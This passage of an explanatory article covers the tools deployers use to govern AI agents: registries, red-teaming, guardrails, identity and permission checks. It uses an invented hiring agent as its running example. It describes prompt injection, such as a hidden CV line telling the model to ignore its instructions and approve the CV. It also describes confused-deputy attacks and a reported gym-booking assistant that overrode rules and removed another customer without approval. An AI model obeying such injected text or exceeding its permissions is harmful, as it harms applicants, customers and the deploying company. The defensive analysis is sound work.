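# Software for managing the risks of AI agents: registries, red-teaming, guardrails, bias analysis and drift monitoring

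## What is an AI agent, and why does running one need special software?

An AI agent combines a language model with instructions, memory and tools, so it can take actions over several steps as well as write text. A chatbot asked to arrange a job interview will draft the invitation, while an agent can open the calendar, find a free hour and send the email. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes the user of a model without tools as its hands, because the model lists the steps and the person carries them out. Agents carry out most of those steps without a person, which is why companies want them and why they are harder to supervise.

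A deployer is the organisation that uses an agent and is responsible for what it does. Software for managing the risks of agents records which agents a deployer has, attacks them to find their weaknesses, checks their actions as they happen, measures whether they treat groups of people unequally, and detects changes in their behaviour. Most organisations already have software that does something like this for their other systems, but it is poorly suited to agents, partly because of how agents work.

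### The parts of an agent and its loop

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government regulator, lists eight components of a simple agent in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026): the model, its instructions, its memory, its ability to plan, its tools, the protocols that connect it to tools and other agents, the controls that limit it, and the logging that records what it did. IMDA added the controls and logging in the current version, after feedback from more than 60 companies.

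Engineers call the software around the model the harness. It passes text to the model, carries out the actions specified in the model's output and checks the results. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a signals intelligence and cyber security agency, concluded from security benchmarks that a well-built harness can matter as much to an agent's capability as the model. Those benchmarks test how well agents find software flaws, so the finding may not fully apply to office work. Still, a deployer that knows only which model its agent uses lacks much of the information it needs to judge what the agent can do.

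An invented company's hiring agent will serve as an example below. The head of recruitment owns the agent. It has four tools: one opens applications and attached CVs, one looks up records in the personnel database, one saves a ranking of candidates, and one sends email. An outside developer supplies the model, and a software vendor supplies the database and the connection to it. The agent handles names, addresses, work histories and old interview notes. Under the company's rules, it may acknowledge applications and ask for missing documents on its own, but a recruiter must approve every invitation and rejection.

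A run starts when an application arrives. The harness combines the instructions, the requirements of the vacancy, the application and a list of the tools the model can use into one text. The model reads this text and produces the next step. Often that step is a tool call, which is a request to other software, for instance to search a database for earlier applications from the same person. The harness passes the request to the database and adds the result to the text. The model then reads the extended text and produces another step, and this repeats until the model gives a final answer or the harness reaches a limit that the deployer has set.

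The model writes a request instead of accessing the database directly, and ordinary software either carries out the request or rejects it. A deployer can therefore add a check between the request and the action.

Many agents make their tool calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data, which Anthropic introduced in 2024. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes how the agent's software asks a server which tools it offers. The server returns a list with each tool's name, a plain-language description and a machine-readable statement of the inputs it accepts. The model picks a tool, the agent's software sends the call, and the server returns a result. If the call fails, for example because a date is in the wrong format, the error message normally goes back to the model so that it can correct the input and try again. This helps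 agents recover from small mistakes, but it also means that an agent may keep trying after a call is refused.

A trace is a step-by-step record of the inputs, model outputs, tool calls and results of one run. IMDA describes a trial that Google ran with Singapore government agencies, in which an agent filled in applications for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, the agent included personal details that the application did not need. The trace pointed to two causes. Sometimes the model had treated the details as relevant, and sometimes it had presumed that it must pass on everything it had. The testers could then write more specific instructions. The tool calls in a trace are firmer evidence than the model's written reasoning, which IMDA cautions may not faithfully explain why the model acted.

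### How an agent differs from a chatbot or a prediction model

In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted a news report about an AI assistant whose user wanted to book gym classes. The assistant altered the gym's booking system to reserve places further ahead than the rules allowed, and it removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved this, and the assistant could not undo it. A chatbot could only have suggested these actions in text, which the user could have ignored. For the hiring agent, the irreversible step is sending email, because a recruiter who can still correct a ranking cannot take back a rejection that a candidate has read.

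An agent's behaviour also varies between runs. An ordinary prediction model, such as one that calculates credit scores, turns a fixed set of numbers into another number and usually gives the same output for the same input. Agents do not, for reasons explained in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance of May 2026 from the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States). A language model chooses words partly by chance, and both the text it is given and the answers it gets from the outside world differ from run to run.

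A short test can easily miss occasional random failures. Suppose the hiring agent mishandles one application in a hundred, at random. The chance that twenty test runs all come out clean is 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 82 per cent. Over 500 real applications, the company should expect about five failures.

Much of the text an agent reads comes from strangers, and some of them write it specifically for the agent. Prompt injection is text, placed in material an agent reads, that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. The standard example is a hiring system. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a hypothetical candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The model reads the line with the rest of the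 CV, although no recruiter sees it.

The title refers to an older attack, in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent that reliably, because a database can keep commands and data apart. A language model receives the company's instructions and the candidate's CV in one stream of text, with no such separation, and predicts what comes next. Developers can train a model to give priority to instructions, or mark which passages are data, and David C accepts that such measures make attacks harder. But he doubts that anyone will ever fix the problem completely, and he advises buyers to beware of products that promise to "stop" it. According to iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed*, the Australian Signals Directorate takes the same view and urges controls in the harness instead.

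If the flaw remains, the damage an attacker can do depends on which tools the agent can call. David C's rule of thumb is to imagine that the attacker has direct access to all of them. With the hiring agent, any applicant might at worst be able to search the personnel database and send email in the company's name.

Finally, other companies own parts of the agent and can change them. The *Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, distinguishes model developers from deployers and from the firms that provide tools and harnesses. A new version of the model can alter how the hiring agent ranks people even though nobody at the company has changed anything. A reworded tool description can do the same, because the model chooses tools by reading their descriptions. The Five Eyes agencies note that agents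 pick tools with persuasive descriptions more often. Under MCP, the list of tools a server offers may also change over time.

The standard itself also changes. In the July 2026 release, the maintainers dropped the opening handshake and the session identifiers that some developers had relied on. Model Context Protocol (2026) reports nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits, so such a change reaches many agents. The maintainers now promise at least twelve months' notice before they remove a feature. Deployers have no such promise about most of the other parts, and some have assigned someone to monitor them. In one of IMDA's case studies, the team that built a report-drafting agent at the accounting firm PwC in Singapore also monitors for changes to the model and puts updates through a formal process.

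### Two official lists of what goes wrong

The Five Eyes agencies and IMDA have each published non-binding guidance that lists risks. The Five Eyes agencies sort the risks by where they arise, while IMDA sorts them by the resulting harm.

The agencies first discuss excess privilege, which is access beyond what the task needs. In their scenario, a company gives a purchasing agent free access to its finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over one minor tool inherits all that access and uses it to approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent did the work. The hiring agent would carry the same risk if its database tool could open every employee's file as well as applicants' records.

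Design and configuration risks come from how someone set the system up. A typical fault is checking permissions only when the agent starts. If the company revokes a recruiter's access to a vacancy at noon, an agent that started work for that recruiter at nine may still be reading the applications.

The agencies' behaviour category includes agents that satisfy the literal wording of a goal but defeat its purpose, as the gym assistant did. The hiring agent, if told to fill posts faster, might favour candidates whose records are quick to check. The category also includes agents that deceive and agents that an attacker has manipulated.

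Structural risks appear when agents and tools depend on one another. One agent produces a false claim, the next uses it as input, and the error spreads even though no single component failed badly. If the hiring agent made up a qualification, a second agent that schedules interviews would receive no sign that it was false.

The last category is accountability. If a rejected candidate asks why, the company might find that the answer is scattered across several logs, or that nobody kept them. Keeping every log does not solve the problem, because the agencies also warn that agents' logs are very large, repetitive and hard to search.

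IMDA's list has five harmful outcomes, and the hiring agent could produce every one of them:

- An erroneous action: it invites a candidate for the wrong day, or misreads a career break as a lack of experience.
- An unauthorised action: it sends a rejection that no recruiter has approved.
- A biased or unfair action: it ranks equally qualified people lower because of their sex, age or ethnic origin. IMDA gives hiring decisions as an example here.
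- A data breach: it emails one applicant's interview notes to another.
- Disruption to connected systems: it repeats a failing search thousands of times and the personnel database stops responding for everyone.

A deployer needs both lists because one cause can lead to several harms. Excess privilege combined with a hidden line in a CV, for example, could lead to a data breach, an unauthorised email or both. The lists also have different gaps. The agencies work in security, and their list has no separate category for unfair treatment, which may well be the most likely serious harm from a hiring agent. Unfair treatment can occur without an attacker or a malfunction that anyone would notice in a single case.

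They also differ on whether a company should run such an agent at all. The Five Eyes agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and hiring seems to be neither. IMDA asks deployers to weigh the risks of each use. One of its case studies covers X0PA, a software company that sells agents to match and rank candidates but leaves shortlisting and final selection to human recruiters. X0PA trains those recruiters to expect particular failures, such as agents misinterpreting unusual career paths or having too little data on a candidate. The case study describes X0PA's safeguards but gives no figures on how often recruiters catch mistakes.

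### Five kinds of tool

The table lists the five kinds of software. One product often combines several of them, and one kind often uses another's output as its input.

| Kind of tool | Question it answers | What it takes in | What it puts out | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent registry | Which agents do we have, and who answers for each? | Details from owners; scans of accounts, networks and cloud services | A record of each agent's owner, purpose, version, tools, permissions and approval; a list of agents running without an entry | Before launch, at every change, and in regular scans |
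| Red-teaming | How could someone make this agent do harm? | A test copy of the agent; a stock of attacks | Traces of the attacks that worked; the share of attempts that succeeded | Before launch, after changes, and at intervals |
| Guardrails | Should this input, action or output go ahead? | Each input, proposed tool call or output; the deployer's rules | A decision to allow, change, block or hold for a person | During every run |
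| Bias analysis | Does the agent treat some groups of people worse? | Decisions, with data on the groups people belong to; matched test cases | Selection rates for each group, and comparisons between them | Before launch, then periodically on real decisions |
| Drift monitoring | Has the agent changed since we approved it? | Traces and results; a baseline, meaning the approved behaviour or measurements | Alerts, and measures of how far behaviour has moved | Continuously after launch |

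The Five Eyes agencies recommend red-team exercises, guardrails that agents cannot override, monitoring for drift, and a trusted registry that operators regularly compare with the agents actually running. For bias, they recommend only that operators watch an agent's outputs for signs of it.

These practices are older than AI agents. In 2011, US bank supervisors told banks to keep an inventory of the models they used for lending and trading, and to have people independent of the builders validate them. The registry and much of the testing before launch come from that practice. Drift monitoring comes from teams that ran machine-learning models for tasks such as fraud detection and found that the models became less accurate as customers and criminals changed their behavior. Red-teaming began in military exercises and spread to software through security testing, in which a company pays people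 to break into its own systems. A bank could describe a model in its inventory by listing the inputs, formula and output, and the entry stayed correct until someone at the bank changed the model. An entry for the hiring agent can go out of date overnight because a supplier changes the model or a tool.

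## How does an organisation know which agents it has?

Vendors use the word "registry" for three different records, so a company has to decide which it is keeping before it can keep the entries up to date. An inventory lists every agent in the organisation, approved or not. An agent registry is the governed record of approved agents. A directory is a lookup service that lets agents, tools and developers find one another.

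Suppose a recruiter in another office builds a copy of the hiring agent. The copy belongs in the inventory as soon as it runs, but it should have no approval in the registry until someone reviews it. It may already be in a directory if the recruiter published its address so that an interview-scheduling agent could exchange messages with it. A developer who finds it there could easily mistake the listing for approval. A manager who counts registry entries will think the company has one hiring agent when it has two.

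Some products combine these records. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, released Agent Registry to all customers in August (AWS, 2026). AWS divides the product into a governance plane and a discovery plane. The governance plane holds every record, whatever its state, so it works as a registry. The discovery plane is a directory where employees and other agents can search only the approved records. The product supplies only part of an inventory, because it automatically detects agents in only some of the places where they can run.

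### A registry entry for the hiring agent

The company's entry might read as follows, with invented details.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Hiring agent, HR-014 |
| Owner | Head of recruitment; deputy: recruitment operations manager |
| Purpose | Rank applicants for advertised posts and write to them. Not for promotion, pay or dismissal |
| Risk tier | High |
| Version | 3.2, live since 19 October 2026 |
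| Model | Supplier's name for the model, with its dated version and settings |
| Prompt | Version 17, with a digest of the text |
| Tools | Open applications (read); look up personnel records (read); save ranking (write); send email (write, irreversible) |
| Data | Names, addresses, work histories, old interview notes |
| Permissions | May acknowledge applications and ask for missing documents. A recruiter must approve every invitation and rejection |
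| Agent identity | Identifier of the agent's own credential |
| Components from others | The model; the database vendor's MCP server, version 2.4; the email service |
| Test results | Red-team report and bias analysis of 12 October 2026, both on version 3.2 |
| Approval | AI risk committee, 16 October 2026, for version 3.2 only |
| Review date | 16 April 2027, or earlier if the model, prompt or tools change |
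| State | Active |

The entry gives the owner as a job title because people leave. Its purpose field also lists excluded uses because a manager could use the same software to choose which existing staff to dismiss, which nobody tested or approved.

A digest is a short string that software computes from a text, and it changes if anyone alters a single character of that text. If the company stores digests of the approved prompt and tool descriptions, it can later check that the running versions match them. It cannot do this for a model on the supplier's computers, so it has to rely on the version name that the supplier reports.

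Programmers already list the components of ordinary software in a "software bill of materials". *AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025), a design for a registry of shareable agents, notes that newer forms of the list also cover models, datasets and configurations. If a database vendor announces a flaw in version 2.4 of its server, a company that keeps these lists for its agents can search them and find every agent that uses that version. Without the lists, someone has to ask each team and rely on its memory.

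Pautsch and colleagues also tie each piece of evidence to one version of an agent, as the table does for the test results and approval. A good result for version 3.1 is weak evidence about version 3.2 if the prompt has changed. Their states for an entry include active, deprecated, retired and revoked, each recorded with a time and a reason in a log that people can add to but not delete from. The company will want such a log if a candidate complains about a rejection a year after the agent was retired.

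### Setting the risk tier

The tier determines how much testing and human approval an agent gets. IMDA treats risk as a combination of impact (how severe the harm would be) and likelihood, and lists five factors for each. The table shows how the invented company scored the hiring agent on each factor, from 1 (low) to 3 (high).

| | IMDA's factor | The hiring agent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | Tolerance of error in the field | Low: an error can cost someone a job | 3 |
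| Impact | Access to sensitive data | Interview notes and work histories | 3 |
| Impact | Access to external systems | Sends email outside the company | 3 |
| Impact | Scope of actions | Can write as well as read, but has only four tools | 2 |
| Impact | Reversibility | Nobody can recall an email that a candidate has read | 3 |
| Likelihood | Autonomy | Follows a set procedure, with approval for the main decisions | 2 |
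| Likelihood | Task complexity | Has to judge varied careers from free text | 3 |
| Likelihood | Exposure to external systems | Reads documents from strangers all day | 3 |
| Likelihood | Outside provider or operator | The company runs the agent, but others supply the model and database | 2 |
| Likelihood | System complexity | One agent working alone | 1 |

External systems appear under both headings because the agent can leak data to outsiders by email, and outsiders can send it instructions in a CV.

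IMDA's lists have no weights, so the company must decide how to combine the scores. Averages can mislead. An agent that deletes old backup files might score 3 for reversibility, 2 for tolerance of error and for scope, and 1 for the other two impact factors. Its average of 1.8 looks moderate, although one wrong deletion could be permanent. Taking the highest score avoids this but puts most useful agents in the top tier, leaving reviewers with too many to check carefully. A reasonable compromise is to let a 3 for reversibility or sensitive data override the average. The hiring agent has high impact under any of these rules.

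Its autonomy score of 2 also assumes that recruiters read what they approve. If they approve without reading, the agent is in effect acting alone and should score 3. The company can guard against this by scoring each agent twice, once with its safeguards working and once as if they had failed.

Dayos, an automation company in one of IMDA's case studies, assigns tiers to actions as well. It scored every type of IT support request on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, fell in the lowest of three tiers. The agent handles these without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a cross-section of its actions afterwards. Another 30 per cent, such as fixes to the connections between two systems, fell in the middle tier because they were only partly reversible. The same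 method would separate the hiring agent's routine acknowledgements from its rejections.

Dayos also put access requests in the lowest tier, classing them as fully reversible. That is debatable, because an administrator can withdraw access from the wrong person but cannot get back any data that person has copied.

### Finding agents that nobody registered

Many companies have agents that they did not approve. In a study by the Cloud Security Alliance, a security industry body, 54 per cent of organisations said they had unsanctioned agents, according to the news site Claw Times. It is unclear who paid for the study. Claw Times also reports a survey by OutSystems, which sells software for building applications and agents, in which 94 per cent of enterprises were concerned about "agent sprawl". IMDA uses the same term for the uncontrolled spread of agents without central management.

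For comparison, a deployer would want to know how many companies keep an inventory, which neither figure measures. Without that number, the 54 per cent is hard to interpret, because a company that has never searched for unapproved agents can truthfully report none.

A search usually starts with the identity system, which holds the accounts and credentials that people and software use to log on. New software accounts are worth checking, as are the permissions employees have given outside applications to read their mail. But this search misses an agent that runs under its builder's own password. For example, the logs would show the activity of the recruiter's weekend copy of the hiring agent as the recruiter's own, though unusually fast.

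Network gateways log connections that leave the company's network. Regular requests to a model supplier's address suggest an agent, but chatbots use the same addresses, so somebody has to tell them apart. The logs do not cover a laptop on a home connection unless its traffic passes through the company's network. They are also little help when the model runs on the company's own machines, because requests to it may never leave the network.

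Cloud accounts offer firmer evidence because the cloud provider knows what it is running. In AWS's registry, an administrator switches on detection once for the whole organisation. The registry then creates draft records for agents on AgentCore, AWS's service for hosting agents, and for those behind the AgentCore gateway. AWS plans to extend detection to its ordinary rented servers, and later to other companies' clouds through partners. Until it does, a team can keep its agent off the list by running it on an ordinary AWS server. InfoQ (2026) describes the registry as indexing agents wherever they run, which is true of the records people enter themselves but not of automatic detection.

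Google Cloud's registry likewise picks up agents on supported Google services. An administrator can pool several projects, the separate workspaces where teams build things, in one "management boundary". If there is no boundary, Google Cloud's *Register agents* tells users to enter by hand any agents in other projects, on company premises, in other clouds or on unsupported Google services. Google Cloud's *Use automatic registration for agents* explains that agents on Google's Kubernetes service, which runs packaged software, are registered automatically only if developers add labels to a deployment file. Developers who forget to report an agent will probably forget the labels too, so the registry would miss that agent.

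Some inventory tools from other vendors read these registries. LeanIX acknowledges that its tool's earlier connection to Google covered only one project at a time and gave customers an incomplete picture. The new version reads Google's registry, so it presumably has the same gaps.

The device management software that companies use on laptops can list installed programs, including agents that employees have downloaded. A typical example is OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people install themselves and instruct through chat services such as Telegram and Slack. IMDA advises against putting it on a main work device that holds sensitive data. Device management software does not cover an employee's own phone or home computer, and it may show an agent running in a web page only as an open browser.

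All these methods are weak at finding agents inside bought software. Suppose the vendor of the company's personnel database adds an agent that summarises applicants, and turns it on in a routine update. It runs on the vendor's servers with the vendor's credentials, so the company's scans find nothing new. Purchase records give the company a list of vendors to ask, but it then depends on their answers. IMDA counts limited visibility into an outside party's agent as a factor that raises likelihood, so even an entry with "unknown" in the model and prompt fields is useful as a reason for a higher tier.

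### Comparing the registry with what is running

Reconciliation is a comparison of two sets: the agents that the scans found running, and the registry entries in the active state. Suppose the company finds 52 running agents, after removing duplicates, and has 40 active entries. It can match 34 agents to entries. The comparison produces three lists of problems:

- Live but not registered: 52 − 34 = 18 agents, including the recruiter's copy.
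- Registered but not live: 40 − 34 = 6 entries.
- Live but different from the record: 5 of the 34 matched agents, among them the hiring agent, which now has a fifth tool that nobody approved.

That leaves 29 of the 52 agents, or 56 per cent, running as approved. Measuring how many registry entries match a live agent would give 34 out of 40, or 85 per cent, but would leave out the 18 unregistered agents.

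Each list needs a different response. For an unregistered agent, someone has to find the owner and then register, restrict or stop the agent. Stopping it before finding its owner may do damage if, for example, the payroll team depends on it. An entry with no live agent may be left over from a finished project, in which case the company should retire the entry and cancel the agent's credential. The entry may also belong to an agent that runs for only part of the year, such as one that handles graduate applications in autumn. A changed agent goes back to its owner and, if the change matters, to testing.

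Matching records across systems is hard because one agent may appear as an account name in the identity system, an address in the network log and a resource number in the cloud. Even a small difference between addresses can prevent a match. Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot Agent Gateway connectivity* explains that its gateway compares addresses exactly, so if a developer registers a Google service under its general address and the agent calls the regional one, the gateway treats the service as unregistered.

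The company can also estimate how many agents its scans missed, using a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose the identity search found 42 agents and the network search found 30, with 20 on both lists, for a total of 52 different agents. The identity search found 20 of the 30 agents on the network list, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all agents, the true total is 42 divided by two-thirds, or 63, and both searches missed about 11. This estimate assumes that the searches are independent, but an agent that one search misses is likely to be missed by the other, so the true total is probably higher than 63.

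### Central, company-run and distributed registries

A company also needs information about outside agents and tools, and developers have proposed several kinds of registry for sharing it. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compares five designs on security, authentication, scalability and maintenance.

The MCP Registry is a central collection of descriptions of MCP servers. The software itself is kept in older registries. To submit a description, a publisher logs in with an account on GitHub, a site for sharing code. To publish under a company's web domain, the publisher must also prove control of the domain by adding a code to its public records. The hiring company can therefore use the registry to check who published the database vendor's server, but not whether the server is safe.

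Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for communication between agents, doesn't need a central list of agents. Each agent has a file called an Agent Card, kept at a standard web address, that describes the agent's skills and how to log in to it. The agent's developer writes the card, and nobody else has to check it.

AGNTCY's directory spreads its records over many operators' computers. Each record's address is a digest of its contents, and the producer signs it with a cryptographic key. Substituting a different description changes the digest, so the substitution is easy to detect. Singh and colleagues accept the criticism that the signing service still relies on a partly centralised source of trust.

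Microsoft's Entra Agent ID is a directory that a company runs for itself and links to its own access policies. Of the five designs, it is the most natural place to record an internal approval. The NANDA Index, a distributed design, adds signed statements about an agent, which other parties can verify.

Such statements are meant to solve the problem of self-declared facts. *AgentFacts* (Grogan, 2025) proposes ten categories of information about an agent, from its identity and model to its performance and supply chain, with different authorities signing the parts they are competent to judge. A security firm might sign the section on security and a compliance consultancy the one on regulation. Each fact can have an expiry time, which is shorter for performance figures than for certificates. AgentFacts is a proposal, illustrated with an imagined example. Grogan also co-wrote the comparison by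 Singh and colleagues. A signature proves who vouched for a fact and that nobody has altered it since, but the signer can still be wrong, and may have an incentive to judge the agent too favourably if its supplier is paying.

Pautsch and colleagues draw lessons from registries of software packages. npm, for the JavaScript language, lets people publish at once with few checks, while CRAN, for the statistical language R, reviews submissions by hand. Openness helped npm grow, but it also made thousands of projects dependent on packages that a single person controlled. In 2016, the author of a trivial package called left-pad removed it, which disrupted thousands of projects. The same could happen inside a company if the database team retired an MCP server without checking the component lists, which would show that the hiring agent and a dozen others used it.

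A registry may also list agents that have been abandoned. Popular npm packages are sometimes inactive, and Pautsch and colleagues expect agent registries to fill with outdated entries that still turn up in searches. They propose that search tools take an entry's state into account by default. Emergence AI, a vendor, adds automatic probes that check whether someone has updated an agent's card recently and whether the agent responds. A response shows that the agent is running, but its owner may have left the company or its purpose may have changed, so a person has to confirm the entry at each review date.

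### What the AWS and Google registries record and enforce

Each record in AWS's registry describes an agent, an MCP server, a skill (a package of instructions that an agent can load) or a custom item. According to CIO Dive, the information recorded includes an agent's ownership, protocols and capabilities, and how to call it. AWS says the registry validates the format of agent and MCP records. This check catches a missing field but not a false description.

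A publisher submits a draft, a curator approves or rejects it, and only approved records appear in searches. Any later edit sends the record back to draft, so it needs approval again. This is a sound rule for an agent like the hiring agent, though Claw Times calls it a point of friction for teams that update often. Those teams can turn on automatic approval, but then a record is approved once someone fills in the form, without a curator reviewing it.

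AWS acknowledges that the product has no built-in review process, though companies can connect their own scans and sign-offs, and that curators have only the information the publisher supplies. AWS plans to add enforcement at run time to make sure that agents "approved for use" are "used as approved". For now, rejecting a record keeps an agent out of the search results but does not stop it from running.

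Google's registry is more closely tied to enforcement. Its Agent Gateway handles traffic for agents that developers have connected to it, and Google Cloud says the gateway checks the registry and the company's access policies before forwarding a request. A developer can run these checks in a trial mode that logs refusals without blocking anything, so anyone relying on the gateway needs to know which mode is on.

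Google's entries contain little information, however. In a Google tutorial, the entry for a demonstration agent includes identifiers, the development framework, web addresses, dates and the description "agent for dj contact info", but no owner, risk tier or approval. The gateway can therefore confirm that an entry exists and that a policy permits the connection, but the entry does not show that anyone has judged the agent fit for its task.

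In the same tutorial, the developer gives every agent in the project a route to every registered destination. With that setting, all those agents can reach any new tool a colleague registers, although the tool may have its own access checks. With either product, a company that wanted the hiring agent's full entry would have to build the missing fields and the review process itself.

### Do the other controls depend on a registry?

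An organisation may be able to control its agents' traffic without a registry, although many claim that a registry must come before every other control because nobody can protect what they do not know about. Google's gateway refuses all outgoing traffic by default. According to its tutorial, it denies requests to or from anything unregistered. According to the troubleshooting guide, however, registration is recommended, and a separate policy can permit unregistered destinations. If the guide is right, the basic control needs only a list of permissions, and registration allows finer rules, down to individual tools.

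An organisation needs to know even less about its agents to limit access to the systems they use. For example, the personnel database can block every account outside the personnel department from opening employees' files, whether a person or an agent is using the account.

The claim is stronger for work that people do on one agent at a time. A team won't red-team an agent it has never heard of, and it can't detect a departure from approved behaviour without a record of what was approved. Even so, a careful team could test the hiring agent thoroughly using only a spreadsheet. A registry's main benefit is coverage. With one, the risk committee can expect a complete list of the high-tier agents that haven't been tested in six months, at least among those registered.

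A company starting from nothing should therefore restrict its most sensitive systems while it is still building the registry. In the example above, limits on the personnel database and on outgoing email may be the only protection against the at least 11 agents that no scan found.

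## How do other systems know which agent is acting and what it may do?

The hiring agent's registry entry lists read access to personnel records, but the personnel database does not check the registry. It opens a record for any account with a valid password. If the agent logs in with an administrator's account, it can also change salaries, even if the risk committee did not approve that. The entry limits the agent only if the agent has its own credential (its identity), the credential is linked to the entry, and the database refuses requests without it.

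Many companies give their agents no such credential. Kalyanasundaram writes in *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents* that they treat agents as human users, shared service accounts or simple programs that keep no memory between requests. If five agents share a service account, nobody can tell from the log which one sent an email.

Kalyanasundaram works for WSO2, which sells identity software, but the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also wants agents to have their own identifiers and credentials. NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* warns in particular about API keys, which are long passwords for software. Anyone who obtains a key can use it, and a key usually gives access to everything a service offers. Developers often leave keys unprotected in settings files and logs.

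### One request from the hiring agent

Suppose a recruiter asks the agent at ten o'clock to rank the applicants for vacancy 318. The recruiter has already logged in, so the company's identity system can issue a delegation, a signed statement that the recruiter has asked agent HR-014 to do this task. The delegation expires at noon. A few minutes later, the model writes a tool call for the personnel record of an applicant who used to work at the company. Four things happen before the database returns the record.

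1. The harness proves which agent is acting. It signs the request with a private key, a secret number that only this agent has. Other systems hold a matching public key, which lets them check the signature but not forge it. The harness should keep the private key out of the text the model reads, because a hidden line in a CV could otherwise persuade the model to email the key to a stranger.
2. The harness presents the delegation, which shows for whom the agent is acting and on what task.
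3. A policy engine, the software that applies written rules to each proposed action and returns a decision, checks this one action. It looks up the recruiter's current rights, the agent's registered scope and the limits of the task.
4. If the decision is yes, the identity system issues a short-lived permission, which engineers call a token. This token allows the agent to read one person's record, in the personnel database only, for five minutes.

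The database checks the token, returns the record and logs that the hiring agent read it on the recruiter's behalf.

NIST points to existing or emerging standards for most of this. SPIFFE gives running software a verifiable identity. OAuth 2.0, which many websites already use to let one service act for a user at another, covers how tokens are issued. An ordinary OAuth token carries a broad label such as "read records", but an extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets software ask for something narrower, such as access to one record. Another extension, DPoP, ties the token to the agent's private key, so a thief who copies the token from a log cannot use it. AuthZEN provides a common format for querying a policy engine.

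### The rule for combining permissions

The policy engine can apply a single rule, in which the symbol ∩ means "whatever is in both sets":

permitted actions = the user's rights ∩ the agent's registered scope ∩ the grant for this task

An action has to be in all three sets. Suppose the recruiter asks the agent to rank the applicants for vacancy 318, consider former employees' old salaries, and compare everyone with the applicants for a director's post.

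| Proposed action | Recruiter's rights | Agent's scope | Task grant | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a work history for vacancy 318 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allow |
| Read a former employee's salary | Yes | No | Yes | Refuse |
| Read an application for the director's post | No | Yes | Yes | Refuse |
| Read an application for vacancy 290 | Yes | Yes | No | Refuse |

The recruiter may read salaries in the file, but the agent may not, because the company decided that past pay should not influence a ranking. The recruiter cannot lift that restriction by mentioning salaries in the request. The agent handles every vacancy, but this recruiter has no access to senior appointments, such as the director's post, and cannot gain it by asking the agent.

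The first term of the rule matches IMDA's rule of thumb that users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have. The other two terms apply least privilege, the principle that a person or program should have only the access its task needs. IMDA also prefers to enforce such limits in software outside the model. For example, a database that will not return salaries is a stronger limit than an instruction not to read them, because the model may not follow the instruction.

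The rule requires a user, but the hiring agent often starts when an application arrives at night and nobody is logged in. The company could have the recruiter in charge of each vacancy sign a delegation that lasts until the vacancy closes. The rule still works in that case, although the policy engine must look up the recruiter's rights each time in case they have moved to another department. The agent could instead act in its own right. There are then no user's rights to limit it, so its registered scope has to be much narrower.

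An allowed action can still be harmful. The rule would let the agent email the right applicant another person's interview notes, and preventing that requires checking the message's content.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone with fewer rights tricks into using its rights on their behalf. The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners use the purchasing agent described earlier as an example. The company had checked the agent's permissions only when it went live, and other agents had come to trust its outputs. An attacker who controlled one minor tool could not approve payments directly, but sent the agent carefully worded requests, and the agent used its own rights to approve payments and change contracts.

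In another of the agencies' scenarios, a company lets an agent install software patches and gives it write access to almost every file. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also to "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because the system checks only the agent's permissions. Under the intersection rule, the policy engine would have refused the deletion because the employee had no right to delete logs.

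The rule gives less protection when an attacker's text arrives during legitimate work. An applicant who hides an instruction in a CV has no rights at the company, but the agent reads the CV while working for a recruiter, and its requests carry that recruiter's delegation. The policy engine cannot detect that the instruction came from the applicant. The rule still limits the damage to what the task allows. The injected instruction could reach the records of people who applied for vacancy 318, whereas an agent with an administrator's account could have opened every file in the company.

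None of this works if the agent uses a person's own password. The recruiter's weekend copy of the hiring agent logs in as a human user, so the database applies only the first term of the rule. The Five Eyes agencies advise that systems refuse any agent or key missing from the trusted registry, but this agent has no key of its own to refuse. NIST raises the same problem with agents that run on employees' computers under local accounts. It recommends a secured harness or a sandbox, a closed-off environment in which the agent can do little damage. NIST expects consumers, who choose their own agents, to keep sharing passwords until the secure method is also easy, and a recruiter in a hurry will probably do the same.

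### Why a check at start-up is too little

A recruiter can lose access to a vacancy while the agent is still working, and an attacker can take over one of the agent's components. The Five Eyes agencies describe a customer support agent whose company added an outside scheduling component without reviewing its privileges. The agent received broad access at start-up and kept relying on that initial approval. After an attacker took over the component, the agent used account-management functions that should have required a new check for each request. The agent was poorly isolated from other agents, so the attacker also reached those that handled billing and refunds.

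The agencies therefore call for a central policy decision on each action. Short-lived tokens limit what an agent can do between decisions. If the company withdraws a right at a random moment in a token's life, the token remains usable for half that life on average. That is four hours for a token that lasts an eight-hour working day, and two and a half minutes for one that lasts five minutes.

If the hiring agent makes six tool calls for each of 500 applications, checking every action requires 3,000 decisions from the policy engine, and the agent has to stop when the engine is out of service. The agencies recommend that the agent stop by default and refer uncertain cases to a person, though a company may be tempted to let requests through during an outage. The agencies' default is clearly right for a hiring agent, since a ranking can wait a few hours.

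### What Singapore and NIST ask for

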